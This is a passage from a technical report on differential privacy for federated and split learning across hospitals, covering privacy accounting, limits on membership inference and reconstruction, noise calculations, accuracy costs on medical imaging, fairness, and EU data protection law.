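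Differential privacy is immune to post-processing, meaning that any calculation on the noisy result keeps the same guarantee as long as it does not use the patients' records again. A server can search for matching images or train a decoder on what it receives, but the limit on what it learns about one patient still holds. The limit also holds against a malicious server if the hospital runs the clipping and noise itself. Such a server might send a layer designed to isolate one patient's gradient, but the hospital would still clip that gradient to a length of at most $C$ and add noise before sending anything back.

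### Adding up the rounds

Every round of training releases more information about the same patients. The simplest way to account for this is to add up the epsilons and the deltas. Fifty rounds at an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001 give a total epsilon of 25 and a total delta of 0.0005. These totals overstate the risk, because the noise in each round is independent and unlikely to help the attacker every time.

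Zero-concentrated differential privacy, or zCDP, gives a closer total. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities of each output on two neighbouring datasets. A procedure satisfies zCDP with budget $\rho$ if, for every $\alpha > 1$,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)^{\alpha}\right] \le \rho\,\alpha$$

The left side measures how far apart the two distributions are, and a larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the outputs that reveal most. With Gaussian noise, each round costs $1/(2\sigma^2)$. These costs simply add up, so $T$ rounds cost

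$$\rho = \frac{T}{2\sigma^2}$$

For the 50 rounds above, $\rho$ is 0.27. The standard conversion, $\epsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$, gives an epsilon of 3.8 at a delta of 0.00001, far below 25.

Random batches reduce the privacy loss further, since a patient who is not in a batch contributes nothing to that round. Hayes and colleagues give the approximation $\epsilon \approx q\sqrt{T \ln(1/\delta)}/\sigma$, where $q$ is each patient's probability of being in a batch. This reduction depends on the attacker not knowing which patients were in each batch.

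### What epsilon means for membership inference

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let $D$ include the patient's record and $D'$ leave it out, and let $S$ be the outputs that lead the attacker to say "this person was in the data". The probability of $S$ under $D$ is then the attacker's true positive rate, and its probability under $D'$ is the false positive rate. So

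$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\epsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

If an attacker wrongly identifies 1% of non-participants as participants, an epsilon of 1 limits the share of participants they can correctly identify to about 2.7%. At an epsilon of 8, the same formula gives 2,981%, which has no effect as a limit because it is above 100%. Swapping the roles of $D$ and $D'$ gives a tighter limit, but it is still 99.97%.

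Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners consider an epsilon below 10 reasonable and one below 1 strong. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, point out that an epsilon of about 10 can in theory allow an attacker to infer an attribute with more than 99% accuracy. They attribute this figure to the crude conversion from epsilon to risk, since attacks in practice are much less accurate. Both positions are defensible, but a hospital that uses a large epsilon is relying partly on the weakness of attacks in practice, and not only on the formal guarantee.

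### Limits on reconstruction

Reconstructing a record is harder than detecting it, because the attacker has to choose among many possibilities. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's probability of success when guessing without seeing the model or messages. Hayes and colleagues show that, when delta is zero, an attacker who does see them succeeds with probability at most $e^{\epsilon}\kappa$.

| Epsilon | Membership: true positives at 1% false positives | Reconstruction: 10,000 equally likely possibilities | Reconstruction: one million possibilities |
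|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6% | 0.016% | 0.00016% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.027% | 0.00027% |
| 4 | 55% | 0.55% | 0.0055% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 30% | 0.30% |

These upper limits assume a delta of zero. A delta of 0.00001 would raise each by at most 0.001 percentage points. At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee puts almost no limit on membership inference but still gives useful protection to a secret with a million possible values.

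The limit is much weaker for an attribute with few possible values. If the attacker initially thinks a patient is equally likely to have diabetes or not, an epsilon of 1 limits their accuracy to 73%, and an epsilon of 8 to 99.97%.

Hayes and colleagues tested their theoretical limits with an attacker who knew every training record except one and saw every noisy gradient. Without a list of candidates for the missing image, the attacker could reconstruct handwritten digits well only once epsilon reached between 100 and 1,000, and small everyday photographs only once it reached between 1,000 and 10,000. An attacker given ten candidates to choose from did far better and came close to the theoretical limit.

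The same epsilon can allow different amounts of reconstruction. With ten candidates, guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At an epsilon of 4, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each record had a 1% chance of being in a batch, and about 32% when nearly every record was in every batch. A consortium worried about reconstruction should therefore calculate that risk from its own training settings as well as reporting epsilon.

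Staab and colleagues write that membership guarantees do not translate to attackers who reconstruct attributes. Kulynych and colleagues prove a translation to re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction, using one formula for all three. The formula uses the full curve of possible true and false positive rates instead of epsilon alone. With it, they needed about 20% less noise than with earlier methods for the same level of risk.

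They applied the formula to state-level results from the 2020 US census, which had an epsilon of 10.6. They calculated that an attacker's accuracy could rise by at most 52 percentage points in the worst case, compared with more than 99 by the usual calculation. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the rise below 0.001 points. But an attacker who answers "no" for everyone is already right 99.99% of the time, so no attack could gain more than 0.01 points. The average doesn't show the risk to someone who has the disease. Under the definition alone, ignoring delta, the evidence could multiply the attacker's odds by about 40,000, turning a probability of 1 in 10,000 into 80%.

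### Where split learning needs noise

In federated learning, a hospital can clip each patient's gradient, average the clipped gradients and add noise once to the result. If it takes several local steps, it adds noise at each step and does not need to add more to the weights it sends.

In split learning, the server has to process each patient's smashed data separately, so the hospital must clip the data and add noise to it for every patient. The number of messages in one pass does not weaken the guarantee, since each concerns a different patient. But if one dataset had an extra patient, the server would receive an extra message and could tell the datasets apart however much noise the message contained. The natural guarantee here is therefore for neighbouring datasets that differ by the replacement of one record with another.

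Labels need their own protection, because noise in the smashed data does not hide a diagnosis that the hospital sends alongside it. For yes-or-no labels, the hospital can use randomised response, sending the true label with probability $e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and the opposite one otherwise. At an epsilon of 0.5, 38% of the labels would be wrong. In a U-shaped design, the labels stay in the hospital, but the gradients it sends back depend on the labels, so the gradients need noise instead.

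The gradient the server returns is safe if the server calculated it only from protected smashed data and protected labels. But the hospital combines that gradient with the patient's original record to update the client's layers, so the new weights contain fresh information about that patient and affect the smashed data of every other patient on the next pass. The hospital therefore has to clip this update and add noise to it too, even if the weights never leave the hospital.

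Freezing the client's layers would avoid the problem. The hospital could use layers already trained on public data and send each patient's noisy output once. The server could then reuse those outputs on all 50 passes, with no more privacy loss than from a single release.

Thapa and colleagues added a noise layer to the client's network because noise in the client's updates does not stop leakage through the smashed data. In a test on handwritten digits, they kept epsilon for the updates at 0.5 and varied the epsilon of the noise layer. Accuracy was about 78% without the layer, 73% with an epsilon of 2, and 40% with an epsilon of 0.5. That epsilon of 0.5 may overstate the protection, because they scaled the noise to how fast the output changes when the image changes slightly, which protects the difference between two similar images better than the difference between two patients. They left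 the formal guarantee to future work.

Wang and colleagues likewise calculate the noise for the smashed data and the updates separately in their masking design. They then drop values at random, which strengthens the guarantee.

The hospital can add the noise at any of its layers, because later layers only process an already protected result. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, found that noise at the input reduced leakage more but badly damaged accuracy, and that noise at the cut layer gave the best balance. In their test with five clients and handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.2% without noise and about 73% when all five used an epsilon of 2. When only one client added noise, its accuracy fell to 66.3%, because the server mostly learned from clean data. A hospital that wants more privacy than its partners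 could therefore end up with a worse model than if they all chose the same level.

### The noise in one release

Suppose a hospital makes one release with an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of 0.00001, and wants to protect against the replacement of one record. It clips the vector it calculates for each patient to a length of at most $C$. Replacing a patient could reverse a vector of length $C$, so the sensitivity is $2C$. Each value in the vector then needs noise with a standard deviation of 9.69 × $2C$, or about $19.4C$.

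For a list of $d$ values, the total length of the noise is about $\sqrt{d}$ times that. If the hospital first averages over $n$ patients, replacing one of them moves the average by at most $2C/n$, and the noise shrinks by the same factor:

$$\text{noise length} \approx \frac{19.4\,C\,\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

The table applies this to the networks and hospital sizes in Li and colleagues' experiments.

| Message | Values | Patient records averaged | Noise length |
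|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt smashed data | 64 | 1 | $155C$ |
| eICU smashed data | 128 | 1 | $219C$ |
| Image smashed data | 2,304 | 1 | $930C$ |
| PathMNIST mean gradient | 235,225 | 17,999 | $0.52C$ |
| Vanderbilt mean gradient | 186,049 | 5,257 | $1.6C$ |
| eICU mean gradient | 1,558,556 | 6,000 | $4.0C$ |

Every row has the same guarantee, although the number of values ranges from 64 to more than 1.5 million. The guarantee requires more total noise as the number of values increases, but the message's norm cannot exceed $C$, so the noise almost completely obscures one patient's smashed data.

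The point at which the designs need equal noise also differs from the dimension count's threshold. Setting $\sqrt{N}/n$ equal to $\sqrt{d}$ gives

$$n = \sqrt{\frac{N}{d}}$$

This threshold is the square root of the one that Li and colleagues calculated. It falls from 2,907 records to 54 for Vanderbilt, from 12,176 to 110 for eICU, and from 102 to 10 for the images. A clinic with 500 records that used the eICU network would have a noise length of $48C$ in federated learning and $219C$ in split learning, so neither message would be much use alone. The dimension count favours split learning for this clinic, but a formal guarantee requires less noise in federated learning.

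These lengths do not predict accuracy. The two designs would use different values of $C$, and the average gradient is usually much shorter than $C$ because patients' gradients partly cancel. The server in split learning also sees many noisy messages, so some of the errors cancel during training. Even so, adding noise before averaging leaves much more noise than adding it afterwards. If a server averaged 17,999 separately protected lists of 2,304 values, the remaining noise would be $6.9C$, compared with $0.05C$ if the hospital averaged the lists before adding noise.

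To keep the same total privacy budget over 50 passes instead of one, the hospital would need to add about seven times as much noise to each message, or $1{,}100C$ for Vanderbilt's smashed data.

The formula also conflicts with data minimisation. Including more patients reduces the noise in the average, and Staab and colleagues note that differential privacy requires more data to reach a given accuracy. A consortium could therefore end up collecting more records in order to protect each one.

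### Sharing the noise among hospitals

Five hospitals can reduce the cost by protecting their combined average. The table uses the PathMNIST example.

| Who adds the noise | Who could still see unprotected updates | Noise in the combined average |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital, enough to protect its own update | Nobody outside that hospital | $0.23C$ |
| Each hospital adds a fifth of the variance, with secure aggregation | Nobody, unless hospitals collude | $0.10C$ |
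| The server, after averaging | The server | $0.10C$ |

With secure aggregation, the hospitals get the accuracy of a trusted server without having to trust one. But a hospital that colludes with the server can reveal its share of the noise, which leaves four-fifths of the intended variance. Each hospital can add a little more noise to allow for this.

Researchers use "local" for two arrangements. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) applies it to a client that adds noise to its own model update, as in the table's first row. In Staab and colleagues' survey, the people who supply the data add the noise before anyone collects the data. The survey's warning that local differential privacy usually causes a large loss of accuracy is about this second arrangement, which is more like split learning, where messages are sent separately,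 than like a hospital adding noise to an average.

### What the guarantee does not cover

Differential privacy does not keep facts about the population secret. Suppose a model shows that people who take a certain combination of drugs often return to hospital. An insurer could use this against a patient whose record was never in the data. This does not violate differential privacy, because the model would show the same pattern with or without that patient's record. Some tasks are also incompatible with the guarantee. *Advancing Differential Privacy* gives the example of outlier detection, whose purpose is to find the individuals that the noise hides.

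The protection covers only the unit the hospital chose. If the unit is one record, a patient's epsilon grows roughly in proportion to the number of records they have. The abdominal CT collection has about 300 images per scan, so an epsilon of 0.5 per image would become about 150 for a whole scan, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

Making the patient the unit solves this but requires much more noise. The hospital averages each patient's gradients, clips the result and then averages over patients. With 115 scans spread evenly over five hospitals, and assuming one scan per patient, each hospital would average over 23 patients instead of 6,916 images. The noise length would rise from $1.4C$ to about $410C$.

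Even a patient-level guarantee depends on good records, because someone registered twice under different names counts as two patients. A hereditary condition may also appear in the records of several relatives. In both cases, the protection weakens gradually as the number of records involved increases, rather than failing completely.

A consortium might also want to hide whether a whole hospital took part. Ponomareva and colleagues say that advanced methods typically need at least tens of thousands of units, which is easy with phone users but not with hospitals. For an average over five hospitals with the image network, the length of the noise would be about $1{,}900C$.

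### Google's keyboard system

In September 2026, Google described a system that offers a stronger formal guarantee but uploads raw data. Daly and colleagues built it for phone keyboards, not hospitals. It relies on trusted execution environments, which are sections of a server's processor that keep data encrypted in memory and can prove which program they are running.

1. The phone checks a public log that lists the programs allowed to use its data.
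2. It encrypts its training data and attaches the list of permitted programs.
3. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
4. The program trains the model, adds noise and releases the result. The company's staff see the result but not the training data.

An outside expert can read the program and check that it adds the promised noise, which was not possible with the earlier system.

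The system also needed a smaller privacy budget. In a test of English-language models with 3.5 million devices in each group, the budget, $\rho$, fell from 0.641 to 0.215, with no significant change in typing speed or how often people corrected suggestions. If delta is one in ten billion, these values correspond to epsilons of about 8.3 and 4.7.

A reconstruction limit makes the difference easier to interpret. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) derives one for zCDP, and for budgets of this size it is

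$$\Pr[\text{reconstruction}] \le \exp\left(-\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\kappa)} - \sqrt{\rho}\right)^2\right)$$

Suppose an attacker wants to recover a four-digit PIN from a phone's data, and all 10,000 PINs are equally likely at the start. The attacker's highest possible success rate falls from 0.68% under the old privacy budget to 0.13% under the new one.

The improvement came mainly from better scheduling. In the old system, phones took part when they happened to be charging and on Wi-Fi, so one phone could contribute to as many as eight of 5,000 rounds. With all the data already uploaded, the new system could spread contributions evenly and limit each phone to three. Hospitals are almost always online, so they would gain little from better scheduling. They would benefit more from averaging over all their patients and adding noise once, without a secure aggregation protocol.

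This design would rank last by dimension count, even though the server's operator could read none of the uploaded values and the published model would have a formal privacy guarantee. If hospitals used it for the Vanderbilt network, they would upload all 2,808 values in each record, compared with 64 in split learning and an average of 35 in federated learning.

The secrecy of the uploads depends on the hardware. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure processors have known weaknesses, and that an outside observer may learn something from side channels such as a program's timing. The key service can only make a best effort to enforce the deadline after which the keys should stop working. If an attacker broke the secure hardware in a hospital version of the system, they would get complete patient records, whereas breaking into an ordinary federated server would give them only model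 updates.

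## What differential privacy costs on medical data

Models trained on very large collections of medical images lose only a few points of accuracy to differential privacy when epsilon is about 8. On small datasets or difficult tasks, the same epsilon can make a model useless. The most detailed measurements come from training on pooled records, so they don't include the extra noise that hospitals must add when each one protects its own update.

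### Chest X-rays and pancreatic scans

*End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging* (Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) describes PriMIA, a system that combines federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy. In tests on children's chest X-rays, the model did about as well as models trained locally without protection, and a gradient inversion attack recovered no usable images. But the task, telling normal lungs from bacterial or viral pneumonia, was coarse, and the study was not designed to measure how accuracy changes with epsilon.

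Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They trained one model to detect eight findings, such as fluid around a lung, on 193,311 chest X-rays from 45,016 patients. They trained another to detect pancreatic cancer on 1,625 abdominal CT scans, each from a different patient. The table gives the probability, in percent, that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

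| Epsilon | Chest X-rays (per image, delta 0.000006) | CT scans (per patient, delta 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 83.1 | 86.8 |
| 1.06 | 85.0 | 95.6 |
| 2.04 | 85.8 | 97.5 |
| About 8 | 87.4 | 99.3 |
| No noise | 89.7 | 99.7 |

Each epsilon covers every step of one training run, because the researchers set the noise so that the last step used up the privacy budget. It does not cover the trial runs they used to choose their settings.

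The X-ray results look better than they are because the guarantee protects each image separately, and the average patient has 4.3 images. An epsilon of 7.89 per image becomes about 34 for that patient, which offers little meaningful protection. An epsilon of about 1 per patient corresponds to the row for 0.29 per image, where the model lost 6.6 points, compared with 2.3 at 7.89. For text, a simple way to protect whole patients is to merge each patient's reports into one record before training, as *Learning to Diagnose Privately* (2026) does when training language models on 20,883 radiology reports.

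The CT figures may also be too favourable. The paper gives the probability of a scan being in a batch as 512 out of 1,625, but the training set had only 975 scans. If the researchers used that probability in their privacy accounting, the true epsilon would be roughly two-thirds higher than stated.

### Small datasets and hard tasks

Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, tested a wider range of budgets on three collections:

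- RadImageNet has 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images in 165 categories.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, which the model sorted by whether they needed immediate treatment.
- The liver collection has 131 CT scans, on which the model had to outline the liver and any tumours.

The first two rows below give Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random predictions and 100 for perfect ones. The other rows give the Dice score, which measures how much the model's outline overlaps the true one. The paper lists a single delta, 0.0000008.

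| Task | Epsilon 1 | Epsilon 8 | Epsilon 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | Epsilon of a billion or more | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Skin lesions | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Liver | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Liver tumours | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

At an epsilon of 1, the RadImageNet model kept 90% of its score, the skin model 30% and the tumour model 3%. The number of images explains only part of the difference. The pancreatic cancer model had just 975 training scans and still scored above 95 at an epsilon of about 1, but its task was easy (it scored 99.7 without noise) and its delta was over a thousand times larger.

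The models also had different starting weights. Ziller and colleagues trained theirs from scratch and rejected pretraining on medical images because it could leak information about the patients in them. The chest X-ray model in the 2024 study started from weights trained on 210,652 public X-rays, and the study's privacy guarantee does not cover the patients in those X-rays.

### What the 2026 review adds

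*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies published up to March 2025. It concludes that models can stay clinically acceptable at an epsilon of about 10, particularly in imaging, but often lose a lot of accuracy at about 1. The table shows some of the results it collects, with epsilon in brackets.

| Data | No noise | Stricter budget | Looser budget |
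|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recordings, accuracy | 99% | 88% (0.9) | 95% (7.5) |
| Skin photographs, accuracy | 69% | 43% (3) | 61% (10) |
| Brain MRI, accuracy | 90% | 82% (1) | 90% (10) |
| Tabular records, area under the curve | 98% | 70% (1) | 92% (10) |
| Tissue slides, accuracy | 82% | 81% (2.9) | 78% (10) |

On the tissue slides, accuracy was higher with more noise, the opposite of the expected effect. This is probably chance, and a gap of three points in a single study is weak evidence of a real difference.

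Some of the loss may also disappear when a model is used at a new hospital. In one multi-site chest X-ray study in the review, scores on data from other institutions were 68% to 90% without noise and 67% to 89% at an epsilon of 1 or 10. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that noise may make a model less likely to fit the peculiarities of its training data.

More than a third of the studies that used methods other than DP-SGD left out epsilon, delta or the accounting method. Without the accounting method, a reader cannot tell whether a stated epsilon covers one training round or all of them.

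The review is inconsistent about whether using a finished model weakens the guarantee. Its theory section treats predictions as post-processing, which does not weaken the guarantee, but according to its discussion, repeated queries use up the privacy budget. The theory section is right about models trained with differential privacy. Queries use up the budget if the system rereads the patient records to answer them, or if its only protection is noise added to each answer.

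### Noise on smashed data

The review covers centralised and federated training, and the evidence for split learning is much more limited. Pham and colleagues report about 73% accuracy on handwritten digits at an epsilon of 2, but their noise formula accounts for only one release of the smashed data. Over 50 passes, with a delta of 0.00001, the total epsilon would be about 18.

The stated epsilon seems too low even for one message. Suppose there are $K$ equally common classes and the server predicts a record's class from its protected smashed data. If the guarantee covers replacing that record with any other, and delta is negligible, then

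$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{e^{\epsilon}}{e^{\epsilon} + K - 1}$$

The definition of differential privacy limits how accurate the server can be. If the server labels most sevens correctly, it must also mislabel every other digit as a seven fairly often. With ten classes, accuracy can be at most 99.96% at an epsilon of 10, 94% at 5 and 45% at 2. An accuracy of 73% at an epsilon of 2 is therefore impossible, unless the noise protects against a smaller change than swapping one digit for another.

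The ceiling is a serious problem for clinical use. If a yes-or-no diagnosis has even odds, an epsilon of 1 limits the server's own prediction to 73% accuracy, just as it limits an attacker's guess. Federated learning avoids this because each hospital runs the finished model on new patients itself, without noise. A split learning project could do the same by giving hospitals the server's layers after training, although noise would still slow the training.

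*Client-Cooperative Split Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one client owns the data and others rent out computing power. The data owner replaces each true label with several invented ones, limits the size of the smashed data and adds noise. The similarity of reconstructed images to the originals fell from 0.50 to 0.03, and accuracy stayed the same or rose by up to 2%.

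These are good results against that attack, but the noise depends only on epsilon and the sensitivity, not on the number of training passes, so the stated epsilon covers all of training only if the owner computes the smashed data once and reuses them. The system also makes altered copies of records to match the invented labels, so a patient's total privacy loss would grow with the number of copies.

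Noise added without privacy accounting can give even weaker protection. The clipping and noise in the 2026 clinical audit by Akter and colleagues correspond to an epsilon of about 1,000 for a single message.

### Why small hospitals need more noise

With DP-SGD, a small hospital pays more for the same guarantee because each of its patients is in a larger share of the batches. If a hospital makes $E$ passes over its data and each patient has a probability $q$ of being in a batch, it takes $T = E/q$ steps. Putting this into the approximation for epsilon under random batches gives

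$$\epsilon \approx \frac{\sqrt{q\,E \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a hospital with 10,000 records and a clinic with 500 both use batches of 100. Then $q$ is 1% for the hospital and 20% for the clinic, so for the same epsilon and number of passes the clinic needs about 4.5 times as much noise ($\sqrt{20}$). Smaller batches would lower $q$, but they would also spread the noise over fewer patients. Ziller and colleagues add that small datasets often need more passes, which further increases the noise required. Rehman, Lopez Pinaya and colleagues (2023), in *Federated learning for medical imaging radiology*, also say that small datasets and the small number of sites in hospital networks make it hard to combine strong privacy with a useful model.

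A consortium therefore has to track each hospital's privacy loss separately. *HIV-PrivFed* (2026), a federated system for predicting HIV risk across 13 naturally different clients, keeps a separate running total for each client. The system also uses a penalty to keep each client's model close to the shared one. The paper reports that, in a common software library, applying this penalty before the noise step disables it without warning. A team that made this mistake could wrongly attribute the resulting loss of accuracy to differential privacy.

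### Giving patients or hospitals different budgets

Zheng and colleagues' method adds more noise to the images that are easiest to reconstruct. On COVID-19 X-rays at a nominal epsilon of 1, it reached 59% accuracy, compared with 42% and 45% for two earlier methods. The reconstructed images were slightly worse than with the earlier methods.

However, that epsilon is set separately for each image, so it does not give the standard guarantee. The amount of noise also depends on the image and can therefore reveal something about the patient. Images that resist today's attack get less protection, even though different images might be more vulnerable to a later attack.

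In *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow*, Sáinz-Pardo Díaz and López García (2026) set a privacy budget for each client as a whole. They divided a public set of medical records by country into ten simulated clients and based each client's budget on how easily someone could re-identify its patients. The models had lower errors than with one fixed budget. The server adds the noise, so hospitals have to trust it. They leave privacy accounting and stricter budgets to later users, so they give no total epsilon for the improved results.

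Their workflow also coarsens the records before training, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. Every client has to adopt the broadest range that any client needs. A clinic with few patients usually needs broad ranges to hide each one, so in this step its small size makes every client's records less precise.

### Rare diseases, age and sex

Across eight findings on chest X-rays, the performance lost to differential privacy had almost no correlation with the number of cases (0.06). Researchers often expect small groups to lose the most, since clipping and noise weaken whatever a model learns from a few patients. Congestion and fluid around the right lung each appeared in 3,275 of the test images, but at an epsilon of 7.89 the model lost 3.8 points on congestion and 1.6 on fluid. The findings that were hardest to detect without noise tended to lose the most.

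Patients under 30 supplied less than 3% of the training images, yet the model's score fell least for them. At an epsilon of 0.29, it fell by 5.2 points for this group, from 91.6 to 86.5, and by 6.9 points for patients over 80, from 88.2 to 81.3. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues think this is because young people's X-rays are easier to read.

The study concludes that private training mostly does not amplify discrimination, but this depends on the measure. Older patients lost more on the ranking scores above. In accuracy, the over-80s' disadvantage shrank from 2.7 points to 1.6, while that of patients in their seventies grew from 0.4 to 1.7.

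Women made up about a third of the X-ray training set and lost slightly less than men (6.2 points against 6.8). On the CT scans they lost more (13.5 points against 11.9), but this could be chance, since there were only three training runs. In a speech study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, noise disproportionately harmed some age groups. Only five of the 74 studies in their review tested fairness, mainly for age and sex.

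A model's performance on a finding with thousands of cases is also a poor guide to its performance on a rare disease. If only one patient in the data has a disease, a model that learned to recognise it would reveal that patient's presence, so a strong guarantee has to prevent the model from learning it. With ten such patients, the model can learn slightly more. If a small oncology practice joins a project because of its unusual cases, the noise could prevent the model from learning from them.

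### More patients, fewer columns

Staab and colleagues distinguish horizontal data minimisation, which means collecting fewer people's records, from vertical minimisation, which means collecting less about each person. Differential privacy conflicts with horizontal minimisation but benefits from vertical minimisation.

A hospital would need about eight times as many patients to lower epsilon from 8 to 1 without increasing the noise in its average gradient.

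Dropping columns reduces the noise. If Vanderbilt's researchers removed half of the 2,808 inputs from their discharge model, the first layer would lose 89,856 weights and the noise vector would be 28% shorter, because its length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. If those inputs were irrelevant to discharge, removing them would lose no useful information. Pham and colleagues use similar reasoning in split learning, shrinking the smashed data to reduce leakage while keeping accuracy higher.

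The choice of columns can also leak information. If a hospital picks columns by testing which ones predict the outcome in its own patients, it should count that test towards the privacy budget, because the test uses those patients' data. Choosing columns based on medical knowledge or public data uses none of the budget.

### Whether a huge epsilon is worth reporting

Ziller and colleagues argue that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent", because even a trivial amount of noise stops realistic reconstruction. Their attacker is a malicious server that designs the network and sets the batch size to one, but has no access to the data. Without noise, it recovered nearly every image. With noise at an epsilon of a billion for the two smaller collections and a trillion for RadImageNet, it recovered none, and accuracy barely changed.

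By the usual standards, these budgets give no meaningful guarantee. At those values the formal limit on reconstruction is 100%, and an epsilon of a trillion is far too large to restrict membership inference. A calculation with the RadImageNet noise shows that both sides are right about the mathematics. That noise has a standard deviation of 0.054 times the clipping limit $C$ on every weight.

Suppose a clipped gradient of length $C$ is spread evenly over the 50,176 weights for a 224 by 224 pixel image. Each weight then carries a signal of about $0.0045C$ and noise of $0.054C$, which is 12 times larger, so an attacker who reads one pixel at a time sees only noise. But an attacker who already has the image can test whether it was in the data by combining the signal from all the weights. The combined signal is $C$, while the noise along the gradient's direction is still $0.054C$, so the attacker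 can tell with near certainty.

An attacker who knows what medical images look like falls between these two. If the images varied in only 20 known directions, close to the estimate for chest X-rays, the noise across those directions would have a length of about $0.24C$, a quarter of the signal. This is only a rough guide, because real images do not vary along straight lines. Still, an attacker with a good generative model might recover images despite noise that defeated the study's attacker, who knew the size of the images but nothing about their content.

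Ziller and colleagues also counted a reconstruction as successful only if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%, but a blurrier image could still be recognisable. They warn against treating their results as permission to use any epsilon, since future attacks may come closer to the formal limit.

The remaining disagreement is about which harm matters. Ziller and colleagues consider membership inference of little practical relevance, because the attacker must already have the record. That is reasonable for a general collection of X-rays, but much less so for a collection of liver tumour scans, where inclusion alone can reveal a cancer diagnosis.

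Adding weak noise is still better than adding none, because it reduces accuracy so little. A hospital that does so should report the noise level and the attacks it tested, and should not tell patients that their privacy is mathematically guaranteed.

### Checking epsilon with an attack

An attack can also test whether a stated epsilon is correct. Rearranging the limit on membership inference gives

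$$\epsilon \ge \ln\left(\frac{\text{true positive rate} - \delta}{\text{false positive rate}}\right)$$

If an attacker correctly identifies 20% of participants while wrongly identifying 1% of non-participants, epsilon must be at least 3. A hospital that had claimed an epsilon of 1 would then know that its software or its privacy accounting was wrong. A failed attack would not confirm the claim, because the attack may have been weak. Epsilon gives an upper limit on the risk and an audit gives a lower limit, so a hospital that reports both shows how far apart they are.

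Small hospitals will struggle to run such audits. With 200 non-participants to test on, a false positive rate of 1% is two people, and one more false positive raises the estimate to 1.5%. One study in Mohammadi and colleagues' review found that membership inference worked better when some outcomes were much rarer than others, even with noise, so an audit should report results for patients with rare diagnoses separately.

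## What data protection law makes of updates and smashed data

A joint training project raises two separate questions under European data protection law. One is whether the hospitals use and share no more personal data than their purpose requires. The other is whether what they share is personal data at all, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Keeping the records in the hospital is a fairly good answer to the first question, but it does little to show that what the hospitals share is anonymous.

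A project can pass the test for anonymity and fail the one for data minimisation, or the reverse. For example, hospitals might train on hundreds of irrelevant columns and release a model that reveals nothing about anyone. That model would be anonymous, but the training would still have used more data than necessary.

### Whether the project needs the data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, sets out how they should assess AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). For organisations that rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis, processing is necessary only if it serves the purpose and there is no less intrusive way to achieve it. Hospitals would struggle to show that a central database meets the second condition, since federated and split learning can nearly match pooled training.

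Regulators should also expect some detail about the purpose, such as the type of model, what it will do and where hospitals will use it. They should check whether the developers considered anonymous or pseudonymised records (in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key), and how the developers filtered out irrelevant personal data before training. Extra data can be necessary for a specific task, such as detecting bias.

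The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote the technology briefing *Federated Learning* (2025) with the Spanish regulator. It states that federated learning may contribute to data minimisation because clients send parameters instead of datasets. A footnote adds that the method does not affect how much data each client uses locally. A hospital that trains on all 2,808 Vanderbilt inputs therefore has to justify them whichever design it chooses.

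The same reasoning applies to each message. If a U-shaped network predicts discharge just as well as the basic version, a hospital would find it hard to explain why the server needs the labels. It is also unclear why the server needs 50 versions of each patient's smashed data if frozen client layers would work well enough.

### Checking data that stay in the hospital

To study the use of federated learning in public health, European researchers interviewed 14 specialists in the method and data protection law, and held a panel discussion with five. They found substantial benefits for data minimisation and for storage limitation, the rule against keeping identifiable data longer than necessary. The main difficulties were checking data at the source and a limited understanding of what could go wrong. These findings are expert opinions, not tests of a working system, but the EDPS briefing raises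 the same problem with data quality.

Suppose one hospital records blood glucose in millimoles per litre and another in milligrams per decilitre. The same healthy result is 5.5 in one database and 99 in the other. Anyone who plotted the pooled values would see two separate clusters, but in federated learning nobody sees both hospitals' data.

The EDPS briefing suggests several checks. The server can request summary statistics from each hospital, or test whether adding one hospital's update improves the shared model. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, finds the entries that two datasets have in common without exchanging the datasets, so it could show how many patients are registered at both hospitals.

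Some of these checks work against the privacy measures. Sharing summary statistics is a further disclosure, which the hospitals also have to justify. Testing one hospital's update requires access to that update, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Data are personal under the GDPR if they relate to a person whom someone can identify by "means reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain this test. They are still a draft, which was open for comment until 30 October 2026.

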